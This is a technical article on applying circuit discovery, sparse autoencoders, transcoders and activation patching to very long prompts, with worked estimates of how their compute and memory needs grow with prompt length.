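# Circuit discovery and sparse dictionaries on very long prompts

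## How the methods work and what grows with prompt length

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations rather than only its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots, which predate its name, from studies of distributed representations in the 1980s, through pictures of what image-recognition networks had learned, to the circuits that researchers worked out inside language models from about 2022. A circuit is a set of internal parts that together produce one behaviour. By mid-2024, researchers could also break up the internal states of models with billions of parameters into pieces that people can often name.

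Most work on circuit discovery and sparse dictionaries uses very short inputs, such as a sentence or a few lines of code. Commercial language models now accept inputs longer than *War and Peace*. In this section, a long prompt is one of about 100,000 tokens or more, and T is the number of tokens in a prompt. Some of the computing resources that interpretability methods need grow in proportion to T, and others grow with its square. Going from 100 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the first kind by a thousand and the second by a million.

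### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "* into about eight tokens. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, and a model should continue it with *small*.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the example, *small* should get the highest score.

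Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In attention, several heads move information between positions in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one. It then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the residual stream. The full table of weights, one per pair of positions, is the head's attention pattern. In the example, a head at the final quotation mark might put most of its weight on *large* and so bring information about that word to the position where it is needed. The MLP is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Doubling the prompt length therefore doubles the MLPs' computation and roughly quadruples the number of attention weights.

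### Explaining one short answer

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. For the example, a researcher could choose a second prompt of the same shape with a different answer, such as *The opposite of "hot" is "*, and run the model on both. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one attention head's output at one position with its output from the second prompt, and records how far the score of *small* falls relative to that of *cold*. A large fall means that the answer depends on what this head carries. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, score heads this way, rank them, and look for the smallest top-ranked set that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that asks GPT-2 to copy a string of letters,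 the set had 61 of the model's 144 heads. There are far too many possible subsets to search, so they score the heads one at a time, and the ranking can miss heads that matter only in combination.

Patching shows where information sits and leaves open what the information is. Single neurons are a poor guide to that, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that researchers train to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

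x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a feature, a direction in the space of activations that ideally stands for one concept, and aᵢ is its strength on the token in question. The constant b is the same for every token. The dictionary is the full list of features. It usually has many more features than x has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. Training encourages this sparsity by penalising both the activity of the features and the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. The average number of features active on a token is called L0. After training, people or other models label each feature by reading the passages on which it is strongest. At the word *large*, one hopes to find a feature for size, and perhaps another for words in quotation marks.

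An SAE describes the vector at one point in the model, with no account of how an MLP turned its input into its output. Transcoders fill that gap. A transcoder has the same sparse build as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and can therefore stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature where separate transcoders might need ten. The substitution is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues put their largest CLT in place of all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, and the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of their test cases. (They had left out the easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80% sure, and those it got wrong.)

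An attribution graph uses these features to lay out how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. With the errors included, the graph's arithmetic reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. Each edge is an estimated direct effect of a source s on a target t:

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

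Here aₛ is the activation of the source, and wₛₜ sums all the linear paths from s to t, including those along the residual stream and those through attention heads. The paths are linear only because the researcher freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale vectors between layers at their values on this prompt. The effects on a feature then add up to the input that determines its activation.

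For the prompt about *large*, Draye and colleagues found 459 features. Pruning, which drops the nodes with little influence on the output, left 82. Most of these fell into four groups, related to *opposite*, *large*, the quotation marks and the answer *small*, and the *large* group fed directly into the answer. This explanation is readable, but because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved from *large* to the end of the prompt without showing why the heads attended to *large*. The graph may also have the mechanism wrong even when the outputs match exactly, since the CLT could compute the same numbers in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing features inside the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The effects generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

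### Three kinds of growth

None of these methods needs much computing power for an eight-token prompt. To show how the requirements grow with longer prompts, this section uses a reference model with the shape of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google DeepMind with about four billion parameters. It has 34 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of 2,560 numbers (the model's width), according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page. Each number takes two bytes.

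The number of positions grows with T, and saving the residual stream means saving one vector per layer at each position. Each vector has 2,560 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 5,120 bytes. Across 34 layers that is 174,080 bytes per token, or 17.4 GB for 100,000 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), by comparison, lists the model's weights at 8.0 GB. In ordinary use, the model can discard each layer's vectors once the next layer has used them, so it never holds them all at once. A researcher who wants to patch any of them, or run an SAE on all of them, has to store or recompute them. Still, 17.4 GB fits on a single data-centre GPU, and the total grows in proportion to prompt length.

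The number of position pairs grows with the square of the prompt length T. A token can draw on itself and on every earlier token, so one attention pattern has T(T + 1)/2 usable weights, which is 5,050 at 100 tokens and about five billion at 100,000. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stream* that one pattern at 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB when stored as a full square table. That is more than all the residual vectors together, and the reference model has 272 heads, each with its own pattern.

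The number of active features grows with T, and the number of links between them grows with up to T². Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position. The figure varies with the dictionary (the GPT-2 graph above has closer to sixty), but a hundred is a convenient round number, and it gives ten million active features on a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A link can run only from a lower layer to a higher one, and only to the same position or a later one, so N features have about a quarter of N² possible links, or 2,500 T². That is 25 million links at just 100 tokens, which is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' observation that short prompts can produce millions of edges.

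| Quantity in the reference model | Growth | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors, all layers | T | 3,400 | 340,000 | 3.4 million |
| Memory for those vectors | T | 17.4 MB | 1.74 GB | 17.4 GB |
| Usable weights in one attention pattern | T² | 5,050 | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Active features, at 100 per token | T | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Possible links between active features | up to T² | 25 million | 250 billion | 25 trillion |

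The last row is an upper bound. Standard attention gives every earlier token some weight above zero, so nearly all of these links technically exist, but most are tiny. If each feature depended strongly on only a few dozen earlier positions, the number of links that matter would grow in proportion to T. A large part of the practical problem is finding those links without first computing the rest.

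The real Gemma 3 4B also has fewer usable attention weights than the reference model, because only 5 of its 34 layers are global, meaning that their heads can draw on the whole prompt. In the other 29, which are local, a token can draw on only the most recent 1,024 tokens. At 100,000 tokens this cuts the number of usable weights by a factor of about six, although the total still grows with T squared because of the five global layers. The successor family keeps this design, with four or five local layers to each global one, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Calculations that treat every layer as global therefore overstate the number of usable attention weights in such models. The 17.4 GB for residual vectors does not change, since every layer still produces a vector for every token.

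### How short the studied prompts are

Most published work uses prompt lengths near the left-hand edge of that table. Rosser and colleagues observe that many recent studies explicitly leave prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs line by line for code written by a two-billion-parameter model, and used them to predict whether each line was correct. When tracing, they skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly 140 tokens at four characters per token. They also capped each graph at 8,192 features. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 82 tokens would reach that cap, and at 100,000 tokens the cap would keep fewer than one feature in a thousand.

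Draye and colleagues worked with sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for a model with seven billion parameters. They argue that short, controlled tasks let researchers analyse circuits precisely. This is reasonable, because a researcher who cannot explain what a model does with eight tokens is unlikely to explain what it does with 100,000. But a short prompt cannot show how a model finds one sentence among thousands of others, or how an instruction keeps its effect over a very long conversation. In their longest experiment, on a model with a window of 8,192 tokens, Draye and colleagues measured whether the model could still retrieve a planted piece of text, but they did not trace any circuits. They write that interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens "remains an open challenge for the field". Rosser and colleagues go further than most, with analyses at 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, but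 they analyse only attention patterns.

Meanwhile, models have come to accept much longer prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that context length, the most text a model can handle at once, rose within a few years from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and in one case ten million. The survey lists mechanistic interpretability of long contexts among the tasks still ahead. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000, more than six thousand times the length at which He and colleagues stopped tracing. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, lists a context window of one million tokens.

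Closing this gap depends partly on how much computing time and memory the methods need. For each method, one can work out how these needs grow with T, which shortcuts reduce them, and what those shortcuts leave out.

The other issue is whether the features remain trustworthy on long prompts, which more computing power alone would not settle. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens, so nothing in its training penalised mistakes from the 65th token onwards. Still, an SAE or a transcoder processes each token's vector separately and receives no direct information about position, so if the vectors at position 90,000 resemble those at position 50, the dictionary should work equally well on both. However, language models themselves can fail beyond the lengths they trained on. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32,000 tokens, extended all but the smallest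 model to 128,000 at the end, and found that predictions got worse rapidly past that point. How well a dictionary works on a long text therefore depends on how much the model's internal vectors change over that text, which has to be measured.

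## Running sparse autoencoders and transcoders over a long prompt

SAEs and transcoders are the easiest of these methods to apply to a long prompt. They process each token's vector independently, so 100,000 tokens take a thousand times as much computation as 100. But their output can take up a great deal of storage if saved carelessly, and researchers nearly always train them on short texts.

### One token's passage

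Take the token *large* at a middle layer of the reference model. Its residual-stream vector x has 2,560 numbers, and suppose that the SAE for this layer has 65,536 features. The SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a table with one row of 2,560 numbers per feature, and multiplying it by x gives each feature a score for how well x matches its row. The constants b_enc shift the scores, and σ then sets most of them to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, σ keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k highest scores on each token. The result, a, is a list of 65,536 strengths, of which perhaps 50 are above zero.

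The second line is the decoder, which computes the weighted sum from the previous section. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions dᵢ, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

A transcoder uses the same two formulas, with x now standing for the vector that enters the MLP. Only the target differs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

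‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where ŷ is the transcoder's output, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, also trained a variant that adds a term W_skip x to the output. This term handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is a simple linear map, which leaves the features free for the rest. At the width assumed here it adds about 4% to the encoder's work.

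### Computing and storing the features of 100,000 tokens

Each number in W_enc requires one multiplication and one addition per token. The encoder therefore performs 2 × 2,560 × 65,536, or about 336 million, operations per token at each layer, and 11.4 billion across all 34 layers. The model needs about two operations per weight, or roughly 8 billion per token before counting long-range attention, so running a dictionary at every layer more than doubles the computation. The encoder has to score every feature because the scores determine which ones are active. The decoder can skip the zeros, so with 50 active features per layer it needs only 8.7 million operations per token across all layers.

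Running the encoders over 100,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at half its peak speed, so it takes a little over two seconds to encode 100,000 tokens and 23 seconds to encode a million.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the dictionary's width and the number of layers it covers. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of Gemma 3 4B at two widths. Running all the layers takes 2.9 billion operations per token with about 16,000 features per layer, and 45.6 billion with about 262,000. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen 3 models. But many questions don't require every layer. On the *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model page, Google recommends using the dictionaries at four selected layers for anything short of full circuit analysis. With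 65,536 features each, those four take 1.3 billion operations per token, about a sixth of what the model itself requires.

Storage needs more care. Saving every feature value, zeros included, takes 65,536 numbers per layer and token. At two bytes each, that is 4.5 MB per token and 446 GB for 100,000 tokens, some 25 times the size of the residual vectors that the features describe. (Two bytes are enough: Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*, found a negligible loss of quality when they ran both model and SAEs at two bytes per number instead of four.)

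Sparse storage keeps only the active features, each as a four-byte index and a two-byte strength. With 50 active features in each of 34 layers, a token takes 50 × 34 × 6 = 10,200 bytes, and the whole prompt takes about 1 GB. The residual vectors take 17.4 GB, about 17 times as much. Sparse storage leaves out the reconstruction errors, so a researcher who needs them has to store another 17.4 GB or run the model again.

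Fifty features per layer also adds up to 1,700 per token, far more than the hundred or so that Ameisen and colleagues report for their CLT. Separate dictionaries count a concept again at every layer where it appears. At 1,700 per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has 170 million active features.

A researcher can encode the prompt in chunks to get the 1 GB without ever holding the 446 GB. A thousand tokens at one layer produce 131 MB of feature values. The program keeps the nonzero values, deletes the rest and moves on to the next thousand tokens. Since no token's features depend on another token's, the result matches that of a single pass, apart from rounding.

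If a researcher cuts the text into pieces and runs the model itself on each one separately, tokens in the second piece can no longer draw on the first, and their vectors change. Inference servers, the software that runs models for many users at once, avoid this with chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt piece by piece but keeps what later tokens need from earlier ones. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified such a server to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. One document's activations could arrive in several batches, so the engineers had to record each chunk's place in the text to join them. On eight GPUs, they collected activations from one layer at 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take about seven seconds, and probably somewhat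 longer in practice because attention takes more computation on long inputs.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

In a CLT, the output for layer ℓ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

A CLT has the same encoders as ordinary, per-layer transcoders, so finding the active features on a long prompt takes the same compute with both. But a CLT needs a decoder for every pair of layers k ≤ ℓ. The table gives the figures for the reference model, again with 65,536 features per layer.

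| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Number of decoders | 34 | 595 |
| Decoder parameters | 5.7 billion | 99.8 billion |
| Memory for all parameters | 22.8 GB | 211 GB |
| Decoder operations per token, zeros included | 11.4 billion | 200 billion |
| Decoder operations per token, 50 active features per layer | 8.7 million | 152 million |

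None of these figures grows with T, but the CLT's memory requirement is large compared with the 80 GB on an H100. Ameisen and colleagues spread the features over many processors. Each processor computes its own features' contributions to the outputs, which are then summed over the network. With a CLT, those contributions go to every layer, so each processor does the same amount of arithmetic as with per-layer transcoders but sends more data, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model.

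Skipping the zeros speeds up a CLT's decoders by much less than the factor of over a thousand that the last two rows suggest, because GPUs are far better at multiplying full tables than at looking up scattered rows. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) timed both methods in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, 32 times the width of the model's vectors, the sparse method was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active. At that threshold the two methods took the same time, although the full multiplication did several hundred times as many operations.

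CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 H100 hours. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours. The second run would take about 18 times as many hours because it has more features and training tokens, and because the larger model has more layers and wider vectors.

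Both figures assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed, which is optimistic for smaller groups. Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B on 307 million tokens. The run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 140 H100 hours. A run of this size would take about 20 H100 hours by the arithmetic behind the Anthropic estimates.

CLTs can still be worth the extra resources. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, since they need fewer features overall. But released CLTs are mostly for small models. McDougall and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and one billion parameters. The CLTs in *Comparing Sparsified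 MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) are for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers studying a larger open model on a long prompt will probably use per-layer transcoders.

### Why the training texts are short

The compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the total number of training tokens, so a billion tokens from books take no more compute than a billion from short web pages. Text length matters earlier, when the researcher runs the language model to collect activations, because each token in a longer text can attend to more positions on average. That average is about 500 positions in a text of 1,024 tokens and about 50,000 in a text of 100,000.

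The amount of computation that attention adds on a long text depends on the model. If each attention head works with vectors of 256 numbers, as in Gemma 3 4B, attention in the reference model takes about 0.14 billion operations per token on the short text and 14 billion on the long one. This raises the model's total from about 8 billion operations per token to 22 billion. In Gemma 3 4B, which has five global layers, the total rises only to about 10 billion. The extra computation is therefore a good reason to avoid long texts in some models but a fairly weak one in others.

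Researchers can also generate the activations once and store them. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22.5 million GB) of activations for *Gemma Scope*. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

Shuffling is harder to reconcile with long texts. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Scope* that activations from the same document tend to resemble one another. A batch drawn from one document therefore has little variety. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle their training data token by token and found that results were significantly worse without this. A complete shuffle requires storing all the activations first, so the usual compromise is to fill a buffer with activations from many texts, shuffle it, and draw batches from it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*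 (2026) uses a buffer of a million tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about the same size.

A buffer of a million tokens holds nearly a thousand texts of 1,024 tokens, but only ten texts of 100,000. Matching that variety with long texts would take about 98 million tokens, which in the reference model is 500 GB for a single layer, up from 5 GB. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used a much larger buffer than most for its SAEs, about 30,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, but even that would hold only about 300 of the long texts. A researcher could instead keep a random 1% of the positions in each long text, which restores the variety but discards 99% of the activations the model computed.

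Nobody seems to know how much variety is enough. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle would not have improved their results much, but they did not test this. If ten documents at a time were enough, the main obstacle to training on long texts would be gone.

### Lengths in recent releases

The text lengths that researchers report are much shorter than the models accept. He, Shu and colleagues cut every document to 1,024 tokens, although Llama 3.1 8B can take 128,000. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which covers diffusion language models (models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right), uses 2,048. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs that learn how long each feature tends to stay active. Text length should matter for this, but the main experiments use 256 tokens because training on longer texts takes more compute. In a preliminary test, the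 median persistence rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 as the training length increased from 32 to 512 tokens. This supports choosing 256 tokens over 512, but the test could not have detected features that persist over thousands of tokens.

Four of the largest releases describe their training in detail but don't give a sequence length: both *Gemma Scope* papers, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen 3 chat models. Three of the four do give the length of the texts used to measure quality.

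| Dictionaries | Language models | Training length | Length in main quality tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia 160M | 256 | |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | Gemma 2 | 1,024 | |
| *DLM-Scope* | Diffusion models | 2,048 | |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 | not given | 1,024 |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3 | not given | 1,024 |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen 3 | not given | 1,024 |
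| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen 3 and 3.5 | not given | |

In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the first 2,048 tokens make up only about 2%. If a dictionary was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, about 99% of the prompt lies at positions beyond the end of its training texts. The published quality figures for *Gemma Scope 2* also cover only about the first 1% of such a prompt.

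## Activation patching on long prompts

Most of the features that a sparse dictionary finds active in a long prompt have little effect on the answer. Activation patching identifies the parts of the computation that do affect it. The basic method runs the model separately for each activation it tests, which is far too slow on long prompts. Faster methods either estimate the effects of many patches together or test only part of the prompt.

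### One patch at a time

Suppose that a 100,000-token contract states near its beginning that the notice period is *sixty* days, and the prompt ends with a question about that period. For the altered prompt, a researcher changes *sixty* to *ninety* and leaves everything else alone. As in the short example about *small* and *cold*, the model runs on both prompts, and then again on the original with one activation taken from the altered run. If L is the gap between the scores of *sixty* and *ninety*, and n is the site of the patch (one component at one position), then

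effect of n = L(original prompt, with n set to its altered value) − L(original prompt)

Researchers put altered values into the original run to test whether the answer depends on a site. They also put original values into the altered run to test whether that site is enough to restore the answer.

Every site needs its own patched run. The reference model has 272 heads, so patching each head at every position of a 100,000-token prompt takes 27.2 million runs. At 22 billion operations per token, one forward pass (a single run over the whole prompt) takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 4.4 seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. The full sweep would take 3.8 years. The same sweep on a 100-token prompt takes 27,200 runs and about 44 seconds.

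Smaller components make this worse because there are more of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A 100,000-token prompt would have over 260 billion.

### Reusing what a patch leaves unchanged

Much of the computation in activation patching repeats earlier runs. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a patch at position p changes nothing before p, and the model can reuse its stored keys and values for those positions. (An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get its attention weights, then uses those weights to add up the values.) *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models generated the same tokens with and without such a cache, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without it.

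In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) calculate that a cache saves about half the computation when they remove each part of a context in turn. Their formula omits the attention computation that grows with T². In the reference model at 100,000 tokens, that computation is nearly two thirds of the total, and the saving is closer to 40%, because the tokens after the patch must be recomputed and have the most earlier positions to attend to.

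A patch also leaves all lower layers unchanged, so a program that has saved the residual vectors can start from the patched layer, which on average halves the remaining work. Together the two savings cut the sweep from 3.8 years to about 14 months. The residual vectors take up 17.4 GB, and the keys and values take up 27.9 GB, or less in models whose heads share them.

The savings depend heavily on where the patch is. At the final position, only one token needs recomputing, and patching all 272 heads there takes less than 1% of the arithmetic of one full pass. A patch near the beginning saves almost nothing.

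The sweep also takes less time when the edit comes later in the prompt. The two prompts produce identical activations before the first changed word, so patches there have no effect and the researcher can skip them. If the notice period came at position 90,000, only 10,000 positions would remain, each with little text after it, and the sweep would take under six days. In the example, the notice period comes near the beginning, so nearly every position remains.

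Approximate reuse could save more computation. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents that edit the middle of a long prompt. It recomputes only the later keys and values predicted to change most, which gets the model to its next token 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast as recomputing everything after the edit. This works for answering questions, but patching experiments measure the small changes in later tokens, and an approximation could erase them.

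### Estimating every patch from three passes

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

effect of n ≈ (n_altered − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The first factor is the difference between the site's activations in the two runs. The second is the gradient, the rate at which L changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying the two element by element and summing the products gives the effect the patch would have if the rest of the model were linear.

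One forward pass on each prompt gives the first factor for every site. A single backward pass from L gives the second, which is the gradient at each site. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, or 18 seconds for 100,000 tokens.

Memory is a harder problem because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the original run, including queries, keys, values and neuron activations. If the reference model has 10,240 neurons per layer and the gated MLP common in current models, these intermediate values take up about 88,000 bytes per token per layer, or 300 GB for the prompt.

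The usual solution is to store only the residual vector entering each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This takes one extra forward pass and reduces the stored activations from 300 GB to 17.4 GB, plus about 9 GB for the layer being processed. With the altered run's head outputs (14 GB) and the model's weights (8 GB), the total still fits in an H100's 80 GB. The program must also avoid storing whole attention patterns, which take 20 GB each, and standard attention software already does this by processing them in small blocks.

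### When the linear estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways for attribution patching to miss an important site.

Saturated attention is one source of error in gradient estimates of a patch's effect. Suppose a head gives one sentence a weight of 0.9975, and a patch to that sentence's key lowers the weight to 0.0025, a change of 0.995. Attention weights follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so the gradient at the starting point predicts a change of only 0.03. On a long prompt almost every weight is close to zero, where the curve is also flat, so I would not assume that short-prompt error rates carry over.

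The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after each patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, this takes about as much computation as ordinary attention. For keys, the computation in a naive version grows with T³, because each of T keys affects up to T queries, each with up to T weights. But changing one key changes only one raw score per query, and the query's other weights all shrink or grow by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the growth to T². The query and key corrections together add less than two forward passes of computation. Their algorithm handles one query at a time, so it can discard each row of weights after using it.

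The other failure occurs when a head's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the score directly by 1.00 and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second part by a tenth, the estimate falls to 0.01 and the head looks unimportant. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. An accidental cancellation rarely occurs in all of these passes. The model has 34 layers, so GradDrop needs 34 backward passes regardless of T, and its computation grows with T only as fast as that of a single pass.

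Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. The table gives approximate times for the reference model on one H100.

| Procedure | Computation | T = 100 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every head at every position | 272 × T forward passes | 44 seconds | 3.8 years |
| The same, reusing unchanged positions and layers | 25–30% of the above | 11 seconds | 14 months |
| Attribution patching, with recomputed activations | about 5 forward passes | 8 milliseconds | 22 seconds |
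| Correction for queries and keys | up to 2 more forward passes | 3 milliseconds | 9 seconds |
| GradDrop | 34 more backward passes | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes |

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most influential sites with far less computation than the alternatives that don't use gradients, and the corrections recovered many of the sites it had missed. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Their single prompt pairs had fewer than 20 tokens each, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the methods are at 100,000 tokens.

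They recommend ranking sites by the estimates and then patching the top ones to measure their actual effects. Checking the top 1,000 in the reference model would take about 22 minutes at 100,000 tokens. This check removes false alarms but cannot recover a site that the estimate ranked too low, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining sites and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

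### Comparing positions across texts

Researchers usually want a circuit that holds over many prompts, and they often want to find the links between components too. Attribution patching extends easily to links, but automatic methods have tended to add up each link's scores over all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that this can hide important links. A link that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and a link with small effects everywhere can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On a name-tracking task in GPT-2, the top-1% lists made by summing scores with and without their signs differed by 17.1%, while lists from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

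Position-aware edge attribution patching scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores edges between positions by swapping one query, key or value, recomputing the attention head's output, and multiplying the change in that output by the gradient.

Scores for individual positions are hard to average when texts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema to divide each text into labelled spans. *War* in one sentence and *Black Plague* in another both get the label *Subject*, although they have different numbers of tokens. The method adds up the scores of all token-level links between two spans and averages the totals over the examples. A language model can write the schema and apply it. Its schemas worked about as well as human ones when the language model also received a record of which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

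The experiments covered three tasks on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, with 500 examples for finding each circuit and 500 for evaluating it. The evaluation measured how often the circuit alone predicted the same token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position, and on a year-completion task they needed orders of magnitude fewer links.

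This method would be hard to use on long prompts. Llama 3 8B has about 26 million links on the single-sentence prompts of the name-tracking task. With three links per head for each pair of positions, the reference model would have about four trillion links at 100,000 tokens. Dividing the document into 20 spans would make the final circuit readable, but the method would still have to score the token-level links first. Opposite effects can cancel within a span, which matters more when a span has 5,000 tokens instead of two. The method also needs all examples to have their spans in the same order, which is realistic for standard forms but less so for conversations or code repositories.

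### Making a matched version of a long document

The two prompts in a patching experiment need the same number of tokens, with corresponding content at each position. For short prompts, swapping one word is often enough, as in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which replaces a single noun, verb or adjective.

A long document may repeat a fact or depend on it in several places. The contract might give the notice period again in a summary and use it to work out a date in an appendix. If the researcher changes only one mention, the contract contradicts itself, and the experiment partly measures how the model handles contradictions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows that conflicting statements can greatly reduce accuracy. Five small models had to retrieve a four-digit code from texts of up to 2,048 tokens filled with similar statements. Accuracy was 97% or higher when no other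 statement gave a different code for the same item, and between 25% and 52% when at least one did.

Removing the relevant passage is also difficult. Deleting it shifts every later token to a new position, and hiding it from attention preserves the positions but leaves a kind of gap the model never saw in training. In Liu's test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 32,000 tokens, hiding irrelevant filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible had no effect. The drop was much smaller in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the effect may not generalize. Replacing the passage with ordinary text of the same length avoids both problems.

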